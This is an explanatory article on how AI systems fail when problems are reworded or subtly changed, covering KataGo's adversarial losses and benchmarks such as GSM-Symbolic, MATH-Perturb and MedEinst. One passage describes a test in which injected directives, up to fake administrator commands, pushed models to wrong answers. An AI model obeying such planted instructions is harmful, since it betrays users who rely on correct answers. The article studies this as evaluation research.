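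The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. Wu said in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026) that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is unsolved. There are too many combinations of ring, liberties and neighbouring groups to cover with examples. He said people also misread some of these shapes at first, but usually grasp the idea once somebody explains it.

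### Two opposite faults

Relying on a background cue leads to mistakes when the cue changes but the right answer doesn't, or the reverse. For example, a network that uses grass to recognize animals fails to recognize a cow on a beach and still reports sheep on a hillside after they have left.

Let *f*(*x*) be the right answer to a task *x*, *m*(*x*) the system's answer, and *t* a change to the task. Suppose the system answers the original task correctly, so that *m*(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

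- **Excessive sensitivity:** *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), but *m*(*t*(*x*)) ≠ *m*(*x*). The right answer stays the same and the system's answer changes.
- **Excessive invariance:** *f*(*t*(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*), but *m*(*t*(*x*)) = *m*(*x*). The right answer changes and the system's answer stays the same.

A system can also change its answer when it should but change it to something wrong, which is an error of neither kind.

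Researchers had mostly studied how image networks respond to tiny changes that people would ignore. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that these networks can also fail to respond to large changes that people would notice. The researchers could replace the visible content of almost any picture without changing the probabilities the network gave for any of its 1,000 categories. They attribute this partly to the usual training objective, which does not encourage a network to use further evidence once a few features are enough to sort the training pictures.

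An average score can hide which fault a system has. Imagine a test made of sets of three questions:

| Question | Right answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens cost £3 each. What do four cost? | £12 | £12 | £12 |
| Lamps cost £3 each. What do four cost? | £12 | £15 | £12 |
| Pens cost £3 each, and the fourth is free. What do four cost? | £9 | £9 | £12 |

Both systems score two out of three. System A gets the wrong answer when the question mentions "lamps", a change that shouldn't affect the answer, and System B overlooks the free pen, which should. A test with only harmless changes would make B look perfect, along with any system that never changed its answer, while a test with only changes that matter would make A look perfect.

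Across many such sets, let *s* be the share of harmless changes that alter a system's answer, and *i* the share of important changes that don't. If the system gets every original right, and its new answer is right whenever an important change alters it, its average score is 1 − (*s* + *i*)/3. A system therefore scores 90% whether *s* = 30% and *i* = 0 or *s* = 0 and *i* = 30%, so a tester who wants to know what is wrong has to report the two rates separately.

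### Why curing one fault can worsen the other

A common defence against excessive sensitivity is to train a network to give the same answer to every picture within a certain distance of a training picture. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can backfire.

The distance between two images of handwritten digits can be measured as the number of pixels that differ. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. If sliding the same 3 slightly to one side changes 60 pixels, a network that ignores changes of up to 15 may still misread the shifted 3, and one that ignores changes of up to 60 will also call the 5 a 3. No threshold works, because turning the 3 into a 5 changes fewer pixels than sliding it.

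A better measure of distance would put every picture of a 3 closer to other 3s than to any 5. Anyone with such a measure could label a new digit by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues use this to prove that finding the measure is as hard as solving the original task.

They then altered digits until people read them as different numbers. On the successful examples from the attack that changed the fewest pixels, an ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, while five networks designed to resist small changes agreed only 27% to 58% of the time. Another network had a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of test digits, changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1) would not alter its correct answer. The guarantee held, but on 50 digits altered by hand within that limit, the network agreed with people only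 12% of the time because it kept giving the original answer after the digit had become a different one.

The trade-off comes from using a crude measure of what counts as a small change. A system that understood digits perfectly would have neither fault. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the hardened networks agree with people more often, but those hardened against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

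### Which fault does the wasp have?

Let *x* be the wasp's arrival from a hunt, when the right response is to inspect her burrow. The change *t* is that she has just inspected it and found nothing wrong. If another visit is pointless, she should now pull the cricket in, and her repeated inspection is excessive invariance. But if she needs the visit to turn round, or if a moved cricket is a sign of danger, inspecting again is still the right response.

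The label also depends on the starting point. Suppose we start when the wasp comes up and finds the cricket at the threshold, ready to pull in. If someone moves it a few inches and she fetches it back, the move should make no difference, yet she inspects again, which looks like excessive sensitivity. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that, in general, the same wrong answer can count as either fault, depending on which correct case one compares it with. Starting from the hunt is closer to what Hofstadter meant by "sphexish", since he complained that having looked made no difference to what the wasp did next. But excessive sensitivity describes Brockmann's persistent wasps just as well, since they pulled the prey in as soon as Brockmann returned it to its original spot.

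### Every skill has a niche

Wang and colleagues remark that KataGo was bound to have weak spots, because perfect play in Go is beyond any computer. More generally, any finite set of examples fits many rules, so a learner has to assume something about cases it hasn't met, and the assumption may be wrong. People also rely on context. They recognise objects faster where they expect them, though they cope much better than networks when the context is missing. Even a calculator, which follows an exact procedure for multiplying, can only handle a limited number of digits.

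If every skill is niche-bound to some degree, the label is not very informative until someone measures how wide the niche is and how performance falls at its edge. The width depends partly on who chooses the cases. KataGo lost 97% of its games against an opponent that set out to build large rings, but in ordinary play, losing every game in which a vulnerable large ring formed would have added at most about one loss per thousand games.

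A tester has to vary a condition by degrees to see how sharply performance changes, because a test at one setting can't show this. Wang and colleagues varied how many positions KataGo searched per move. The adversary won every game when KataGo did not search, 97% at 4,096 positions, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. More search helped, but too slowly to be a practical defence, since searching ten million positions took over an hour per move. The win rate of the newly trained attack on the nine-round network fell much faster, from 81% to 4% when the search grew eightfold.

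Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests that depart clearly from the training conditions, have a well-defined right answer, and are too hard for most current systems. Choosing hard tests is useful for finding faults but unsuitable for measuring the range of conditions in which a skill works, because a tester who keeps only the items that systems fail will make any skill's range look narrow. To estimate how often a skill fails, the tester must choose changes to the usual setting before seeing the results, and include some that should be easy.

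A system is also safer if it signals when it is outside its usual setting. MYCIN's reply of "unrecognized response" to a new bacterium was unhelpful but safe, because the doctor knew to look for help elsewhere. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, which gave its user no reason to check the ring of stones.

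## Do language models fail when a problem is reworded but stays the same?

A system that can calculate the price of four pens but not four lamps has learned something narrower than multiplication. Researchers test for this fault, excessive sensitivity, by changing a problem's wording, names, numbers or appearance while keeping the right answer, or at least the method for reaching it, the same. In 2023 and 2024 they found large drops in accuracy. Rewording a school maths problem lowers later models' accuracy very little, but changing a robot's instructions or camera images lowers it more. Even the best models answer easy questions less reliably than their accuracy on a single try suggests.

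### Likely and unlikely answers

Language models learn to predict text one piece at a time from the pieces before it (autoregression). In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) therefore expected models to do better on tasks that are common in their training text, and on answers that are likely as text, even when likelihood has nothing to do with being right. They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using eleven tasks.

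One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The method is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was unlikely. It also did better with a shift of 13, which people have long used online to hide spoilers and punchlines, than with rarer shifts.

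A reader who can't make out every letter of a word does well to guess the more common word. The same reasoning can explain GPT-4's errors:

odds of reading A over reading B = (how much better A fits the letters) × (how much more common A is)

Suppose the correct reading fits the coded letters 20 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times more common in ordinary text. A model that combines the two factors will favour the wrong reading by 5 to 1. A program that shifts each letter exactly can ignore how common each reading is, because only one fits. Relying on likelihood works well for repairing misprints but badly for decoding unusual messages, so the skill is tied to a niche, much like a mayfly's search for water.

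McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) took 100 school maths problems from GSM8K, a public collection that developers often used to compare models, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in every template 50 times gave 50 tests of 100 problems each. A model that had memorised the original problems instead of learning the method should do worse on these tests than on the originals.

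Most of the more than twenty models tested scored lower on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Gemma2-9b, a small Google model, fell from 87% on the 100 original problems to an average of 79.1% on the new versions. O1-preview, an early version of o1, fell from 96% to 92.7%. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%.

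Mirzadeh and colleagues also pointed to how much each model's score varied between the 50 tests. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* that scores on 100 questions vary by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. Gemma2-9b's scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so their spread is not evidence of fragility.

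Gemma2-9b scored about 2.6 standard deviations higher on the originals than its average on the new versions, which would be unusual by chance for a single model picked in advance. But every model took the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, all the models' scores would drop together, and counting how many had dropped would add little evidence. One reason to suspect this, given by Ivanova and colleagues, is that the templates often produced larger numbers than the originals had. A model that uses the right method may still make more mistakes when multiplying larger numbers.

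These criticisms don't apply to the most striking result, which came from adding a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, about 32 for GPT-4o and about 65 for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. These drops are too large to be due to chance. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause hardly helped.

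GPT-4o's two results point to different faults. Its steady score with new names and numbers is hard to explain if it had simply memorised the answers. Yet it seems to have treated a number in a word problem as something to use, which is a good rule for most school exercises, whose writers seldom mention five small kiwis for no reason. (Whether it is fair to break that convention without warning is a question about the test as much as the model.)

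### Rewording by degrees

Mirzadeh and colleagues either added a clause or didn't, so their test couldn't show how performance changes as a disturbance grows. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the same 100 problems in several ways, each at five levels of severity. A language model wrote the altered versions. Automatic checks rejected any that changed the original numbers or that another model judged to have changed the meaning. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed, including 389 that made a problem unanswerable. Those 389 are a different kind of test because they change the right answer.

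The table gives the percentage each model got right. In every row but the first, heavier changes to the text count for more.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Different wording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Different layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
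| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| On-topic padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Different wording lowered each model's score by 1.5 to 4 points. The two strongest models, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, were almost unaffected by misspellings, layout changes, irrelevant sentences or padding, even at the highest level. Both were well behind the leading models when the study came out in August 2026, so this robustness isn't limited to the newest systems.

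Weaker models had different weaknesses. Misspellings lowered the score of phi4-mini, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, by 25 points. Irrelevant sentences didn't lower its score, but they lowered that of the more capable gpt-4o-mini by 21 points. A more capable model is therefore not always harder to distract. Golsefid also used software to extract each model's final answer, and the software took the last number in the response if the model hadn't followed the requested format. Some of gpt-4o-mini's errors could have come from this step.

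Irrelevant sentences lowered o4-mini's score by 1.4 points, while irrelevant clauses lowered o1-preview's by 17.5. The drop has probably shrunk, but the tests differ too much to compare the figures directly. Mirzadeh and colleagues designed their clauses to invite a wrong calculation. In Golsefid's test, an automatic judge had to confirm that each added sentence was irrelevant, and this check may have removed the most tempting ones.

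GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model that had memorised the answer to a problem could still give it if the problem was reworded but kept its original numbers. High scores on such problems show that the rewording didn't stop the model from giving the right answers, but not that it worked them out. Only new numbers, as in GSM-Symbolic, can test that, and they may make the arithmetic harder. A tester could avoid this by choosing new numbers of the same size as the old ones.

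All four models did worse when given conflicting instructions. Golsefid left the problem unchanged but added a directive that pointed to a wrong answer. At the lowest level, the directive was a mild suggestion, such as "perhaps" or "consider" followed by bad advice. Higher levels used hints to apply the wrong operation, then orders to ignore the problem, and finally commands presented as coming from an administrator. The two strongest models fell below 80% of their normal accuracy only at the highest level, but gpt-4o-mini did so at the second.

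This harmless change is unusual because developers train models to follow instructions, so a model that obeys an administrator may be doing what its developers wanted. The result shows that a forceful sentence can override correct arithmetic, which matters to anyone whose model reads text written by strangers. It is weaker evidence that the model can't do the sum.

### Instructions to a robot

School problems test reading and arithmetic. RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tasks, also tests whether a model can act on what it reads and sees. Huang, Wang and colleagues tested four recent models on it in October 2026 (*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*). At each turn, the model receives camera images, the robot's measured position and a short history of what it has tried. It then chooses where the arm and gripper should go, and separate software turns that choice into commands.

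In the basic tasks, the robot has to, for example, straighten an object or pick one out by its colour, size, number or type. The researchers then changed one thing at a time and kept the tasks and layouts the same. The first row of the table gives each model's usual score out of 100, and the other rows show how many points it lost. The scores include partial credit, so they aren't simple success rates.

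| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual score | 99 | 96 | 97 | 86 |
| Lost: instruction reworded | 13 | 11 | 18 | 9 |
| Lost: camera moved | 14 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Lost: background or lighting changed | 16 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Lost: robot starts in another pose | 20 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Lost: pictures degraded | 32 | 77 | 20 | 26 |

Rewording an instruction lowered these models' scores by 9 to 18 points, several times as much as rewording a maths problem lowered the older o4-mini's. Huang and colleagues ran each case only once, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary when the same case is repeated unaltered. But all 20 changes lowered the score, and chance alone would have raised some, so the losses look real, even if a gap of two or three points between models means little.

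Degrading the pictures by dropping frames, covering part of a lens or adding visual noise is not a harmless change, because it removes information the robot may need. Opus still scored 76 with the degraded pictures, so they must have contained enough information for most of the task. Sol scored 18, so most of its loss must have come from how it handled the pictures rather than from missing information. Sol had nearly matched Opus on the clean pictures, and a user could not have predicted this drop from its usual score of 96.

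Scores fell less for some systems trained specifically to control robots. Paimon, for example, scored 90 on the basic tasks and averaged 87 on the altered ones, while Astra fell from 99 to 80. Paimon's developers may have trained it on similar variations, which would explain the smaller drop even if the training didn't improve its understanding of instructions.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

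Most of these tests give a model one chance at each version of a problem. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) set out to measure how often a model gets easy questions and their close variants right every time.

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family consists of an original question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout, and may change the right answer, but they keep the underlying logic. In one question, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. In another, it must count the coffee mugs at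 the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

Kelly and colleagues chose the original questions in May and June 2026. Each question had to test a single simple ability and be easy to explain, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models available at the time also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore contains only questions that some model had already got wrong, and we would expect the same models to do better on easy questions in general.

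Eighteen models took the test in November. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and, given four tries, solved every family at least once. Under the stricter scoring, as Faisal describes it, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries. The same five models passed an average of 85.8% of families under this scoring. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

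According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, which confirmed that the questions were easy. The raters averaged 90.8%, and the best models were more accurate than that on a single try. Faisal doesn't report how often a person would get all 16 answers right, so the exam doesn't show that people are more consistent than models.

### What sixteen right answers imply

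If a model's errors are independent, its chance of getting every answer right shrinks with each try, just as a wasp's chance of still being in the loop did. Passing a family requires 16 right answers, so a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of families. The result for the best five models matches the roughly 86% expected for five tries (0.97⁵), but this is a coincidence and not evidence that their errors are random. Astra had 97.8% accuracy on single tries and passed 92.4% of families, compared with the 70% expected if its errors were independent.

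So the errors cluster in certain families rather than occurring independently, and answers in the other families are nearly always right. The next table shows four imaginary models with the same accuracy but different patterns of error.

| Where the errors fall | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over every family | 97% | 61% |
| 15% of families, with 80% of answers right in each | 97% | 85% |
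| 10% of families, with 70% of answers right in each | 97% | 90% |
| 3% of families, with every answer wrong | 97% | 97% |

The pattern in the second row comes close to the real results for the five best models, though it can't be exactly right because real families will differ in difficulty. Roughly, these models hardly ever fail on about six families in seven and are wrong perhaps a fifth of the time on the rest. The pattern in the last row doesn't fit, because the models solved every family at least once in four tries, which shows that they could find the right answer but didn't do so reliably.

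Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most jobs with many steps, because small risks add up. If errors are independent and each step is 97% accurate, jobs with 23 or more steps will fail more often than they succeed. If errors cluster in certain steps, the outcome depends much more on which steps a job contains. A short job that includes an unreliable step may fail one time in five, while a long job without one may nearly always succeed.

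As a test of rewording, the strict score has the drawback of combining two kinds of failure. A model can fail a family because a variation caused an error, or because it sometimes gets even an unchanged question wrong. Suppose one model answers both the original and a reworded version correctly 80% of the time. Another always answers the original correctly but gets the reworded version right only 60% of the time. Both average 80%, but only the second is sensitive to the wording.

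A tester can tell the two models apart by checking how often one answer in a pair is right and the other wrong. The first model's answers differ this way in 32% of pairs, whether the two questions are identical or reworded. The second model's differ in 40% of pairs that mix the two versions, but in an average of 24% of pairs that repeat the same version. Only a difference between the mixed-version and same-version rates is evidence of excessive sensitivity to wording. The same caution applies to the Peckhams' wasp, because her count changed from day to day even though the trick stayed the same.

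### Where the remaining errors are

Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Rojas reports that 31% involved a position, direction or path in a picture and 23% came from miscounting objects. The exam had more questions with pictures (316) than with text alone (228), but each picture question was still about twice as likely to be answered wrongly, or more if some of the other errors also came from picture questions.

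Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. That makes sense if the mistake happens before the reasoning starts. A model that sees five mugs where there are six can reason correctly from that count and still give the wrong number. The results in RoboColiseum are consistent with this, since degraded pictures hurt all four models' performance more than any other change, though moving the camera hurt Opus almost as much.

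Few tests have stayed the same long enough to show how much consistency has improved. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that leading models of early 2025 could solve graduate-level problems and still fail elementary ones, and that this gap didn't seem to be shrinking in larger models. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which covers agents (models that act in a loop and use tools), reports that reliability improved slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. The reliability gains were moderate in highly structured settings and barely visible in open-ended tasks.

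Measuring rare errors takes many questions. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a thousand tries, a tester who picks questions at random needs about 3,000 right answers in a row. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out that even a score of 99.9% would mean 1,000 failures in every million queries. They cut the number of tries needed by a factor of up to 156 by focusing on the kinds of question a model is likely to get wrong.

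## Do language models give the familiar answer when the problem has changed?

A well-known puzzle starts with one pair of newborn rabbits. Every pair produces another pair each month once it is two months old, and no rabbit dies. The number of pairs each month is 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. Each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it, and there are 144 pairs in the twelfth month. If the first pair is permanently infertile, no rabbits are born and there is still one pair in the twelfth month.

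Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, gave language models an altered puzzle of this kind, in which the rabbits are "permanently infertile". One reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, took the rabbits to be temporarily infertile, and went back to the usual growing sequence. Another model, which didn't reason at length before answering, correctly concluded that the number of rabbits stays the same.

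The reasoning model's mistake is excessive invariance, because its answer stayed the same when something that mattered had changed. It is also the closest parallel to what Hofstadter saw in the wasp, which was the usual response to a situation that looks familiar but differs in one relevant fact. The rabbits are a clearer example than the wasp, because a second look inside a burrow may have some use, while an infertile pair certainly has no young.

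### Changes that defeat the old method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares changes to a problem that leave the original method of solving it intact with changes that make that method fail. It uses 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a public collection drawn from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem, changing as few words as they could. Both versions have new answers, but the original method solves only the simple one.

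In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in a row, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit in a row, but the second presenter must also be in the middle. That happens one time in three, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, worked out that the three must sit consecutively and then gave the original answer, 1/12. It got the hard version right in ten of 20 tries, and three of its ten errors were of this kind.

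The table gives the percentage of problems that five of the 18 models solved.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals, by 5 to 32 points. Habit can't explain the whole drop, because many of the changes also made the problems themselves harder. For example, the students raised the degree of a polynomial or made the numbers too large for a solver to try every case.

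To estimate how many errors came from habit, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to old assumptions or an old method. With only 20 errors, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 19% to 64%. If it is 40%, o1-mini got roughly 8% of the hard problems wrong out of habit.

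In one unusually clear mistake, o1-mini solved a changed equation correctly but answered the original question about it. The original problem asked for every whole number that satisfies an equation. The hard version changed the equation and asked only for the smallest such number. O1-mini's mathematics was right in all 20 tries, but in five of them it gave both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of only 10. Its other 15 answers were correct.

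Models seldom repeated the original answer. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than a tenth of the errors on hard versions matched it. o1-mini's score fell by 15 points on altered versions of problems from MATH's training set and by 17 points on those from its test set. If the model had been reciting solutions from its own training text, we would expect a larger drop on the training-set problems. It seems to have carried over a method or an assumption more often than a memorised answer.

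The researchers also showed each model the original problem and its solution before asking the altered one. This helped nearly every model on the simple versions. On the hard versions, models solved many problems they had previously missed but missed many they had previously solved, so most improved by less than 5%. Some answers would have changed anyway, since models vary from one try to the next, but a worked example that no longer applies seems to hurt nearly as often as it helps.

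### Reasoning back to the usual puzzle

Jang and colleagues collected 164 altered problems: 84 mathematical problems and 80 puzzles based on ten classic ideas. The alterations make most of the puzzles trivial. In one, twelve coins are identical, but one is rumoured to be heavier, and the solver must say which one is heavier. In another, the solver must measure out three gallons and has a three-gallon jug.

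Four of the models can answer either directly or after writing out long reasoning, so we can compare the two ways of answering within the same model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the puzzles and on altered problems from the AIME, an American math competition.

| Model | Puzzles, direct | Puzzles, with reasoning | AIME, direct | AIME, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 43.4 | 29.6 |
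| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 52.2 | 46.1 |

Reasoning lowered the puzzle scores of the two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, by about 30 points. It lowered Claude's score by 20 points and didn't change Gemini's. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, scored 38% on the puzzles, compared with 30% for the ordinary model it was built from. Long reasoning therefore doesn't always lead back to the familiar version, though it often did in some models of early 2025.

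The mathematical results are less trustworthy, because some of the answer keys are wrong. The paper prints six of these problems in full, and three have faults:

- One asks when (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) equals 2. The key accepts both 3 and −1, but −1 turns the fraction into 0/0.
- One asks for the least possible value of *a* + *b*, where *b* can be any number greater than 1. There is no least value, because *b* can always be a little closer to 1.
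- One assigns the digits 1 to 9 to nine letters, with the first six digits consecutive, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The key says 1/36. But (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4)/(7 × 8 × 9) is 6/504, or 1/84.

A model that correctly solves a problem with a wrong answer key gets no credit, which may penalise careful reasoning more than careless reasoning. Six examples can't show how many of the 84 keys are wrong, but they are a good reason to give the puzzles more weight.

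The puzzles' answer keys can be debatable too. In one puzzle, a new car arrives at a partly full infinite garage, and the attendant has to make space. The expected answer is to use an empty space. Moving every car along by one, as in a famous puzzle about a full hotel with infinitely many rooms, would also work, so a model that proposes this has missed the easy solution but hasn't said anything false.

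### Did the user make a slip?

Someone who reads a famous puzzle with one odd detail may suspect that the writer misquoted it. Some reasoning models wrote that the puzzle they were given might be a misquotation. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Jang and colleagues gave a model a version explicitly labeled as not a Tower of Hanoi problem. The model treated the label as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

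Whether that guess is sensible can be worked out like the best reading of a coded word, from how common slips are and how likely a slip is to produce these particular words. Suppose 100 people misquote a puzzle for every one who alters it on purpose. Suppose also that one deliberate change in 100 makes the rabbits permanently infertile, but only one slip in 100,000 does. The odds of a slip are then 100 × 1/1,000, or 1 to 10, so a deliberate change is ten times as likely. These numbers are invented, but people who misquote a puzzle usually drop or swap a word, and hardly ever add a sentence saying that this isn't the familiar puzzle. If a slip does seem likely, the model can mention it and answer both versions.

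Two further changes to the test would help distinguish a guess about what the user meant from a habit. Testers could state that the alteration is deliberate. They could also keep the logic but replace the rabbits with an unfamiliar story, so that the model has no famous version to fall back on.

| Cause of the errors | After a statement that the change is deliberate | After a change of story |
|---|---|---|
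| The model assumes a slip | Most disappear | Most disappear |
| The familiar wording triggers a familiar method | Most remain | Most disappear |
| The altered problem is too hard | Most remain | Most remain |

Jang and colleagues tried the first of these on Qwen3-32B, with three different wordings. They told the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. In a separate trial, they cut the model's reasoning short at 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and made it answer at once.

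| Condition | Altered AIME problems, % right | Original AIME problems, % right |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 29.6 | 72.8 |
| Told there were no typing errors | 36.0 to 42.7 | 69.9 to 75.7 |
| Reasoning cut short | 51.5 | 28.7 |

The statement raised the score on the altered problems by 6 to 13 points, with margins of error of about 7 points. If most of Qwen's errors had come from correcting supposed slips, the statement should have helped much more. Such corrections may therefore explain some of the errors but probably not most of them. The faulty answer keys weaken this conclusion because they hold the score down with or without the statement.

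Cutting Qwen's reasoning short helped more with the altered problems but badly hurt its performance on the originals. Perhaps Qwen often reached the right answer early and then reasoned its way back to the usual problem. The altered problems are also easier, so they may just need less reasoning. By contrast, OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher on altered MATH problems when it reasoned more, going from 26.5% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38.5% at the highest.

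On Golsefid's unanswerable school problems, all four models reliably declined to answer when a problem left out essential information or cited invented evidence. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, they tended to calculate an answer. So the models could object to a faulty question, but often didn't when it still contained the numbers for a calculation.

### Familiar diagnoses

Misquotation is a much less natural explanation in medicine, because a patient's symptoms have no famous original. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair points to one disease. The second keeps most of the patient's story but replaces the details that distinguish this disease from a close rival, so the rival becomes the right diagnosis. The name refers to what psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect, in which a habit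 of thought blocks a better solution.

The next table shows how often three leading models from late 2025 answered the first case correctly and how they then answered the second.

| Model | First case right | Of these: changed to the right diagnosis | Kept the old diagnosis | Changed to another wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
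| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |

GPT-5 scored 95.8% on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, according to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026). It solved only 54% of the unaltered cases here, so the alterations can't explain most of the gap between its MedQA score and its score on the altered cases. Chen and colleagues had chosen patients for whom two diseases were almost equally likely.

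That choice makes the 52% harder to interpret. A model that can't tell two diseases apart might always name the same one. Whenever that disease is right in the first case, the model will seem to keep the old diagnosis in the second out of habit, even if it only lacks the knowledge to choose.

The researchers' checks on their cases suggest that the models had some of this knowledge. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 judged whether each altered case pointed to the new disease, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of the models judged that it did. At least one of GPT-5 and Gemini must therefore have accepted the new diagnosis in every pair. Yet when they had to make the diagnosis themselves, GPT-5 got both cases right in only 16% of pairs and Gemini in 11%. Agreeing with a diagnosis is easier than finding it, but the difference is hard to explain by ignorance alone. The cases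 seem sound, since four physicians examined 1,500 pairs and approved 96%.

In more than a third of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning left out the changed symptoms. In the others, it mentioned them but analysed them too little or explained them away. Chen and colleagues then built a procedure that makes a model look up what distinguishes the candidate diseases and check which expected signs are missing. This raised the share of pairs in which Qwen3-32B got both cases right from 12% to 20%, and adding a store of experience from earlier cases raised the share to 24%.

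*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions designed to trigger habitual answers. In one, a patient with no brain is taking a drug that prevents blood clots. Mention of such a drug often leads to a question about bleeding in the brain, which is impossible in this patient. GPT-4o still argued for a brain bleed, citing the patient's abnormal brain-wave recording. Another question involves a blood pressure reading and an amputated limb. A doctor who distrusts a reading normally takes it again, and o1 recommended doing so on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

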